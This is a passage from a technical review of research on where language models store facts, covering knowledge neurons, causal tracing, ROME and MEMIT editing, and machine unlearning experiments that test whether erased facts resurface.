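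For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing the neurons selected by this rule removed 34% of answers in the original wording and 30% in the others. Perplexity rose by only 9%, and 88% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Under this rule, inconsistent facts behave almost like consistent ones. Chen and colleagues present the result as support for query localisation, because the rule accounts for differences between wordings. But if the neurons were specific to individual queries, it should be hard to find a set that affects every wording with so little damage elsewhere. It seems more likely that each wording uses some neurons of its own and a shared group, and that searches on single wordings often miss the shared group.

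Two controls would help to settle this. The first is to repeat the search after a change that leaves the question unchanged, such as adding a neutral sentence before the prompt. If the consistency score is just as low, rewording isn't the cause. The second is to plant a fact in known neurons, as Chang and colleagues did with sentences, and check whether searches with different wordings find those neurons.

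### A filter that assumes stability

Dai and colleagues' filter, which keeps a neuron only if it recurs in most wordings of a fact, can't show whether the fact or a wording has been located either. The filter removes neurons that change with the wording, and Dai and colleagues treat the rest as the fact's neurons. This assumes that a stable set exists, and adjusting the threshold hides the cases where it doesn't.

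Niu and colleagues' figures for LLaMA-2 7B show how often that happens. At the initial threshold, which requires a neuron to recur in 70% of the prompts, 12 of the 34 relations averaged less than one neuron per fact. The average was 0.04 for the relation between a work and the language it was written in. The procedure then lowers the threshold, which ended at about 36% for this relation. A reader who saw only the final list would find the usual handful of knowledge neurons and couldn't tell that some of them were absent from well over half of the wordings.

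### Traces of reworded prompts

The same check is possible for layers. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe a graphical tool for exploring where models process facts and the effects of editing them. They used it to run causal traces on reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Answer | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
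| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

These are single cases, chosen to demonstrate the tool. Benz and colleagues say that the results tended towards a similar region of the model and that the variation needs closer study. But they head this part of the paper with the claim that causal tracing is a poor predictor of where knowledge is, which six prompts cannot establish. All six peaks lie between layers 12 and 20, roughly the band that Meng and colleagues reported. The traces weaken the case for locating a fact in one layer much more than they weaken the hypothesis that facts are somewhere in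 the middle layers.

The peak also moves easily when nearby layers have similar effects. If restoring layer 16 recovers 40% of the answer's probability and restoring layer 20 recovers 39%, a tiny change in either value can shift the peak by four layers. Tracing the same prompt several times with fresh noise would show how much the peak moves when the wording stays the same.

The traces for two of the Eiffel Tower prompts peak at layers 16 and 20, although both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Because GPT-2 XL is a left-to-right model, it performs exactly the same computation on those tokens in both clean runs. If both peaks lie on the subject's tokens, the difference must come from the random noise or the rest of the prompt rather than from how the model looks up the tower. The words in the rest of the prompt may collect the information at different depths. The layer where a trace peaks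 thus depends partly on the layer at which information from the subject reaches later words, so rewording the prompt can move the peak even if the fact is stored in the same place.

In the first two Space Needle prompts, the logit lens already placed "Seattle" among the ten highest-scoring words at layers 3 and 2. Benz and colleagues suspect an early match between "downtown" and "Seattle", since the effect disappeared in the third wording, where "downtown" comes before the tower's name and the prompt ends in "of". So part of the model's preference for the right answer can come from one word in the prompt and depend on how the prompt is phrased.

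### Grammar in two neurons

If attribution finds neurons for wordings as well as for facts, it may find them for almost anything a model predicts. Niu and colleagues tested this on grammar, using sentences in which a determiner must agree with a noun, such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. They masked the determiner in BERT's input and ran the search that Dai and colleagues had used for facts, with the same thresholds.

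Each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun was placed in 1,000 sentences. One neuron in layer 9 was identified for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in layer 10, was identified for most of the combinations with "this" or "that" and for none of the plural ones. By the standards of the knowledge neuron literature, these two neurons store grammatical number.

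This result, too, is neat partly because of selection. Niu and colleagues left out a neuron in layer 11 that came up for about 90% of the singular combinations, because it also came up strongly for a few plural ones. When BERT had to predict the noun instead of the determiner, the same search produced more than twenty neurons each for singular and plural.

The two neurons do have an effect. Setting the plural one to zero lowered the probability of words like "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used in the search, and raised the probability of most singular determiners. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can also describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron's effect reflects which words tend to occur together and only resembles a rule of grammar.

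Suppressing the neurons also seldom changed the outcome. BERT had scored the right determiner above the wrong one in every test sentence, and it still did so in 94.8% of them with the neurons suppressed. That drop of 5.2 percentage points was the largest across four sets of sentences, and the others were between 2.0 and 2.7 points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Dai and colleagues' editing method produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

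The grammatical neurons were mostly in BERT's topmost layers, where Dai and colleagues had found the factual ones. Niu and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. The two kinds of neuron may share a location only because searching at the blank favours the top layers.

Causal tracing gives Niu and colleagues less support. They repeated Meng and colleagues' averages over facts in GPT-2 XL and again found an early MLP site and a late attention site, with a weaker MLP effect at the late site. This pattern disappeared for agreement between determiner and noun. For agreement between subject and verb, the MLP modules had their strongest effect at layers 30 to 35, after the attention peak at about layer 25. So facts and grammar give similar results under attribution at the blank but not, on average, under tracing. Niu and colleagues do show that some individual facts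 also lack the separation between the two sites, and they are right that the averages conceal this.

### Edits that don't carry over

Niu and colleagues also tested rank-one editing, which rewrites one MLP matrix so that the subject's key leads to a new object. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked whether an edit survived a simple rewording, such as "Canada's capital is" for "The capital of Canada is". Niu and colleagues also required an edit to hold when they reversed the relation and when they replaced a word with a synonym. They drew the test cases from PARAREL.

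| Edit | Later prompt | Edit passes if | Cases | Success on the edited prompt, GPT-2 XL | Success on the edited prompt, LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa → Rome | Rome is the capital of | "Canada" is likelier than "Italy" | 703 | 99.79% | 100% |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada → Italy | The capital of Italy is | "Ottawa" is likelier than "Rome" | 234 | 96.37% | 100% |
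| Anaxagoras works in the field of philosophy → linguistics | Anaxagoras is a | "linguist" is likelier than "philosopher" | 568 | 99.82% | 100% |

The edits almost always worked on the prompt they were made for, but they worked much less often on the later prompts in both models.

After an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", GPT-2 XL completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". After another edit made it write "The authors near the taxi drivers is", it made the same mistake with "the authors near the dancers" but still used the plural verb for "the pilots". The second edit changed the verb after "the authors" but did not change the general rule of agreement.

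A model could fail some of these tests even if the edit had changed the fact. Making Rome the capital of Canada doesn't imply that it is no longer the capital of Italy, so a model that accepted the change could still complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Changing someone's field of work also needn't change their occupation. A philosopher can work in linguistics, and a model may have learned "Anaxagoras is a philosopher" as a separate fact. The toothache example is a fairer test, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing and the rest of the prompt is identical.

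### Patterns or knowledge

From these results, Niu and colleagues argue that MLP modules don't store knowledge but "token expression patterns", regularities about which words follow which. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The search that finds knowledge neurons finds neurons for grammatical number just as easily, so what it finds isn't specific to facts.
2. Those neurons follow how often words occur together, even where this departs from the grammatical category.
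3. Suppressing them rarely changes the model's choice, so the decision depends on the rest of the network.
4. Successful edits fail when one reverses the relation or uses a synonym. Somebody who knows that Rome is the capital of a country also knows which country has Rome as its capital, and knowledge about toothache is knowledge about tooth pain.
5. So whatever the edits and suppressions change is a pattern of words, and "knowledge" is the wrong name for it.

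One can reply that this standard for "knowledge" is stricter than the one the tracing work claims to meet. Meng and colleagues wrote about factual associations, and in their account the subject is the key and the object is part of the value, so the memory works in one direction. Similarly, a telephone directory sorted by name stores everybody's number but is nearly useless for finding out whose number one has. An edit to what follows "Canada" should not affect the prompt "Rome is the capital of", because "Canada" does not appear in it. The hypothesis therefore predicts the failure to reverse, which is evidence against localisation only if one assumes that a model stores both directions together.

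The reply is much weaker for synonyms and rewordings. Tracing papers describe their results in terms of triples, and a triple is supposed to be the same whichever words express it. If a change to a supposed location affects "toothache" but not "tooth pain", the location holds an association with one name. One could save the hypothesis by saying the model has a separate key for each name, but then the fact has as many locations as the subject has names.

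Because the method also finds neurons for grammatical number, finding neurons for capitals is no evidence that they store knowledge rather than a preference for certain words, though they could still store knowledge. The weak effect of suppressing neurons is evidence against a small store under any definition, because suppressing a part that held the fact by itself should change the answer.

### One fact in seven languages

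Translation is the most extreme kind of rewording, since it can change every word while keeping the triple the same. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for "language-agnostic" knowledge neurons, which contribute to recalling a fact whatever language the question is in. They used 7,849 facts covering eight relations, with several wordings of each question in each of seven languages: English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Finnish and Hungarian.

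An earlier method searched for neurons separately in two languages and kept those found in both. With seven languages, few are found in all seven. Cao and colleagues instead average each neuron's scores over the wordings in one language and subtract a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. They then rescale the results, repeat the calculation across languages, and keep the neurons whose final score is above a set fraction of the highest.

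This rule selects for stability twice, so the chosen neurons will look stable across wordings and languages even if most of the neurons involved in a fact are not. The existence of the list therefore can't show that facts have a common location. The effect of erasing the neurons is better evidence. The table gives the averages over the seven languages.

| Model | Facts erased, selected neurons | Facts erased, random neurons | Unrelated answers unchanged, selected neurons |
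|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 57.1% | 34.2% | 8.5% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 64.3% | 38.5% | 9.5% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 68.2% | 40.9% | 10.1% |
| Multilingual BERT | 48.7% | 29.1% | 7.2% |

Erasing the selected neurons removed more of the target facts than erasing random ones, by 20 to 27 points, so the selected neurons do matter across languages. But erasing them also changed about 90% of the answers to unrelated questions, which makes the result poor evidence about where one particular fact is stored. Cao and colleagues explain that affecting a fact in many languages requires editing a relatively large number of neurons. Erasing random neurons did as much general damage, so some of the selected neurons may still be specific to the fact. Neurons selected for a different fact would make a better comparison, since neurons that are important for every question would then appear in both sets.

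The positions of the selected neurons raise the same doubt, because in all four models a disproportionate share were in the last few layers. One would expect a component used for seven languages to act before the model selects a word in one of them. General-purpose neurons near the output, like those Balogh found in GPT-2 small, would fit this distribution at least as well as a shared store of facts would.

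Cao and colleagues' results bear on the dispute over unstable scores. The effect of suppressing or amplifying the selected neurons fell by 14% to 18%, depending on the model, when they used only one wording per language. It fell by only 7% to 10% when they kept the multiple wordings but replaced the averaging across languages with a simple overlap of lists. Combining several wordings therefore finds neurons with a larger effect, as it did for the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, and a list based on one prompt probably mixes neurons involved in the fact with others involved in the wording.

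## Whether editing a location confirms it

Tracing can't show what the weights hold, so researchers also edit them. The argument behind this is simple:

1. A researcher changes the weights of one part of the network and nothing else.
2. Afterwards the model puts the Space Needle in Paris under several wordings, and still gives its old answers about other towers.
3. So the fact about the Space Needle was in that part.

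Step 3 also needs the premise that an edit succeeds only, or at least best, where the model stores the fact. If an edit almost anywhere in the network can produce "Paris", a successful edit is no evidence of where "Seattle" came from.

### Rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues used this argument to test their hypothesis about the middle MLP modules. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes only the second matrix W of one module. If K and V hold, column by column, the keys and values already in this linear memory, ROME adds a new pair (k*, v*) by solving

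minimise ‖Ŵ·K − V‖² subject to Ŵ·k* = v*

which has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ·k*)

The term v* − W·k* is the difference between the module's intended output for this subject and its current output. The matrix C = K·Kᵀ measures which neurons tend to be active together, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse of C puts more of the change on neurons that distinguish this subject from others, which disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

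To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME goes through three steps.

1. The key. It runs the name after 50 random snippets of text, reads the neurons' activations at the last subject token each time, and averages them to get k*.
2. The value. It searches by gradient descent for a vector that, as the module's output at that token, makes "Paris" the likely continuation. A second term in the objective penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. No weights change during this step.
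3. The insertion. It applies the formula once.

The three-neuron module from earlier shows how this differs from editing single neurons. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower has (1, 0, 1). Suppose the neurons' weights for the "Paris" logit are 2/3, −2/3 and 4/3, so the module adds 2 to that logit for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Space Needle. The smallest weight change that raises the Space Needle's value to 2 and keeps the Eiffel Tower's the same adds 2/3, 4/3 and −2/3 to the three weights. The edit therefore changes the weight of neuron 3, even though that neuron is inactive on the Space Needle.

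On the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues, an edit would leave alone any neuron whose key doesn't match the subject. ROME can alter every entry of an MLP layer's output matrix W, which has roughly 10 million entries in GPT-2 XL. The change is rank-one because every neuron's value vector moves along the same direction Λ, by different amounts. The two views lead to the same edit if each subject activates its own neuron. Otherwise, a ROME edit can succeed even if no single neuron held the fact.

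### What the edits achieved

Meng and colleagues first tried ROME on zsRE, a standard set of factual questions, making 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. Each edit comes with a paraphrase of the question and an unrelated fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the first two columns, the correct answer is the new one.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
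| No edit | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

An efficacy of 99.8% and a paraphrase success of 88.1% support the hypothesis less strongly than they seem to, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer comes close to these scores, and MEND, a second network that learns to predict weight changes, does better on paraphrases without relying on any assumption about where facts are stored. The scores in the last column barely change for any method, because a randomly chosen fact is too unrelated to the edited one for the edit to affect it.

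Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with similar subjects that the edit should not affect. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more likely than the old one on 96.4% of paraphrases. The old object remained more likely for 75.4% of the similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects. Editing the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues made the new object more likely on only 28.7% of the edited statements themselves, compared with 22.2% before any edit. Treating the matrix as one memory evidently works much better for editing than treating each neuron as an entry.

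Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18, inside the band that causal tracing had identified. They took this match as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But both results were averages across facts. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, a fact whose trace peaks at layer 20 should be easier to edit there than at layer 6.

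### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they restored windows of five MLP layers, took the largest effect over all tokens, and expressed it as a share of the probability lost to the noise. They then edited the same fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. Their measure of success was

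rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false object. A rise from 0.02 to 0.951 scores 0.95.

The traces peaked at layers throughout the network. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but the traces for many facts peaked outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The edits still worked, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

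At layer 6, facts with a stronger trace were, if anything, slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score and reported how much variance each predictor explained.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once one knows which layer was edited, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

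These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because if nearly every edit scores close to 1, there is almost no variation for a trace to explain. Most of the 0.947 must come from layer 28, where the published prediction errors imply that edits scored close to zero on average. Edits there could hardly score higher, because the top layer's output at the subject's last token can't reach the end of the prompt.

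This objection doesn't overturn the finding, because Hase and colleagues also used measures without a ceiling. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in success on paraphrases, which left plenty for the trace to explain, but the trace added just 2.4 percentage points. They also found no stronger link in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE questions, or when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero.

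Hase and colleagues tested whether the trace might fail to predict edit success because most facts are spread so thinly that any edit hits part of them. They looked at the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers reached half of the peak effect. The trace still added almost nothing to the prediction, 0.2 points.

The scatter of the peaks is less reliable than the lack of correlation because it depends more on the window size. With a window of ten layers, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which favours layer 5. Narrower windows push the peaks towards both ends of the network, so some of the facts "stored" in layers 1 to 3 may appear there because of the window. The regressions gave nearly the same results with windows of five and ten.

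If the average trace correctly identified early to middle layers as good places to edit facts in general, the regressions would attribute this to the choice of layer. The experiment is therefore compatible with the average match that Meng and colleagues reported. But for these models and editors, it rules out using a fact's own trace to decide where to edit that fact.

There may be no single best place to edit. Hase and colleagues also measured how much an edit disturbed the model's other descriptions of the subject. Later layers were generally better on this measure, roughly the reverse of the trend for the other scores.

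### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores a true answer to a noised prompt, while ROME makes the model give a false answer to a clean one. This difference could explain why tracing results and editing success are unrelated, so Hase and colleagues devised four variants of the editing problem. In their example, the standard edit changes the model's completion of "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" from "Spain" to "Sweden".

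- Tracing Reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain". It used only the 489 facts whose answer had a probability of at least 2%.
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject and changes the weights until the model answers "Spain" regardless.

Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input, target and direction as causal tracing. The table shows how much variance the trace explained, in percentage points, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

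| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that the noisy input creates the small link between tracing and editing in the last row, Fact Forcing. Amplification also raises the probability of the same target, but the trace adds at most 1.1 points there. Lowering the probability instead, as in erasure, doesn't strengthen the link either.

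The gain is still only about 3 points because the two procedures put different things into the network. Tracing restores a state that the intact model computed, so it can help only where that state carries something useful. Editing can make any change that raises the probability of "Spain", including one the model would never compute by itself. The change only has to be made at a layer from which it can still affect the answer, and whether it can depends much more on the layer than on the fact.

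### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, the first about where a running model carries the information and the second about where an intervention best changes the output. On this reading, the tracing results can still be correct, but a successful edit doesn't add support to them. That would affect much earlier work, since many localisation papers validate their findings by editing the part they have found and checking whether the behaviour changes. Such an experiment needs a comparison with parts that the method did not pick out.

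They also suggest that an edit in one layer works by overriding what other layers contribute. Suppose several middle modules together add 6 to the logit of "Seattle", and the module to be edited supplies 1 of that. ROME replaces that module's output for the subject, which removes its share, but the others still add 5. The edit succeeds if the new vector adds more than 5 to "Paris". ROME's objective doesn't require it to find or remove the other contributions.

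Part of the old fact would survive an edit to one layer even if the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues is true. In their account, the subject's properties accumulate over many middle layers, so the edit leaves the other layers' contributions in place, unless the outputs of later modules happen to change to match it.

Hase and colleagues sum up the idea by saying that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. This resembles the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP module could hold any fact, but an edit could override a fact without this being true. An artificial vector at a layer might override the right answer even if ordinary training would never store facts there. The two groups also disagree about whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2021) for the claim that reordering layers changes a model's behaviour very little,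 while Hase and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that arbitrary swaps damage it greatly.

A failed edit is equally poor evidence that a fact is stored somewhere else. Benz and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that ROME can severely damage a model when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity rose about fiftyfold. The damage came from an abnormal denominator in the update formula, not from where the model stores China's continent, and a corrected implementation avoids the problem.

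### An edited birthplace

If an edit overrides a fact, the new answer should behave differently inside the network from the old one. Benz and colleagues used the logit lens to examine one such case in GPT-2 XL. The unedited model completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". The first sign of this answer was "Cape", presumably from Cape Town, which entered the ten highest-scoring words at layer 39. "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24.

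Benz and colleagues count this as 15 layers earlier and argue that an edit to the stored fact should have surfaced at about the same depth as the original. Their figure compares the layer where "Germany" reaches first place with the layer where "Cape" reaches eighth. The gap is 18 layers if first place is used for both. A causal trace would have pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and editing there gave similar results.

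This fits the override explanation well, but it is only one fact, and an early appearance doesn't prove that the edit was in the wrong place. ROME optimises its vector until the new answer is very likely. A vector that strong might make the answer appear early even if ROME wrote it where the birthplace had been stored. One could test this by using ROME to write "South Africa" into a model that already stores that answer. If the answer then also appeared as early as layer 24, the early appearance would come from the strength of the edit.

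### Removing a fact

An edit that replaces an answer only has to make the new answer more likely than the old one. Removing a fact is harder, at least if "removed" means that nobody can recover it. Any copy left in the weights may then resurface, so one would expect location to matter more. This is a practical concern in machine unlearning, which tries to delete private or dangerous information from trained models.

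The Fact Erasure results seem to contradict this expectation, since the trace added at most 0.3 points there. But Hase and colleagues counted a fact as erased when its answer became unlikely in response to the prompt or a paraphrase. A model can meet that standard by suppressing the answer in later layers while earlier layers still compute it.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used stricter tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They compared two ways of choosing which weights to train. "Output tracing", which includes causal tracing, ranks parts of the model by their effect on the answer. "Fact lookup" searches for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's representation. To find these layers for facts about athletes' sports, they chose the ones where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the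 parts that write the answer directly, then the MLP modules that act through those parts. They trained the same number of weights with each method and with a random selection.

The clearest results come from 16 or 64 athletes whom Guo and colleagues reassigned to a wrong sport.

- When they asked in multiple-choice form, the model gave the new sport far more often after fact-lookup edits, by more than 40% over the other methods.
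- When they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half, up to 63% of the old knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after fact-lookup edits.
- After edits guided by output tracing, a probe on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. After fact-lookup edits, it recovered the least.

Guo and colleagues explain that output tracing favours the parts of the model that extract an answer and format it as required. Damaging those parts stops the model from giving the fact in response to one kind of question, but retraining can repair them. Changing the parts that look up the fact stops it from entering the residual stream.

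The retraining test is good evidence for this. The probe test is weaker evidence, because editing a late layer can't change the states before it. If output tracing selects mostly later parts, a probe will still find the old sport in the early layers, however well the edit works. The advantage also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues reassigned everybody who played a given sport to golf, most ways of choosing which weights to edit did about equally well. On CounterFact, fact-lookup edits held up better under multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, but retraining recovered too little from any of the models to tell the methods apart.

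Their edits guided by output tracing often did no better than training the whole network, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The two papers differ on whether another kind of localisation can do better.

Later work is divided on whether editing a location confirms that it stores a fact. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions that localisation had picked. If this result holds generally, there is no fixed set of weights that must change for a model to forget. The result could also mean that the localisation methods were no better than chance at finding the right weights. In a pretrained model one can't tell which explanation is correct, and comparing localisation methods would only show whether they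 agree.

### Erasing facts from known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got around this by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored, much as Chang and colleagues had done with memorised sentences. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people with email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, scattered across the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. They chose three groups for the models to forget and three to retain.

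The planting experiment bears on the claim that many places could store a fact. The models learned personal details in an arbitrary 5% of their weights, and a preliminary test with randomly chosen whole heads and neurons worked about as well. So training can put such facts in arbitrarily chosen places. However, the models learned more when training could use all the weights, and 1% or 2% of the weights was too little for usable memorisation.

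Boglioni and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit descends from ROME and edits early to middle MLP modules. MemFlex uses gradients to choose modules. SimNPO trains the whole model to avoid the unwanted answers. They added a fourth method, OracleGrad, and gave it the exact location of the weights that held the facts. The table gives the share of answer tokens that the 1-billion-parameter model still produced correctly. They tested the model on email addresses for the people to be forgotten, and on a different kind of detail for those to be kept.

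| Method | People to be forgotten | People to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% |

Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO scored 0.515, and the other two ordinary methods did no better. OracleGrad scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could change only the weights in the right set.

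SimNPO is the most informative case for judging the argument from editing. It removed most of the answers while preserving those about the people it was meant to spare, which would satisfy step 2 of the argument, but its changes were almost unrelated to where the facts were stored.

Precision did seem to affect whether the facts stayed forgotten. Boglioni and colleagues retrained each model briefly on other people's details and then asked up to 200 times for each of 100 forgotten email addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. But SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driving licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

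Location may not explain the whole difference. OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from SimNPO, and the comparison lacks a version of OracleGrad with a random set of weights of the same size, which would show how much of its success comes from knowing the right weights. AlphaEdit is not a fair test of causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues relied on earlier advice about which layers to edit instead of tracing these models. Methods that work on whole modules are also poorly suited to targeting scattered single weights, although restricting the precision score to the modules each method could edit did not improve it.

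Some researchers have started to treat location as only one consideration among several. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) keeps the unlearning objective fixed and studies which weights it should update and whether that choice should change later, using evidence about where the knowledge is stored as one input. Because a dense model may not store what it memorises in any one place, Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine memorised content to chosen weights from the start.
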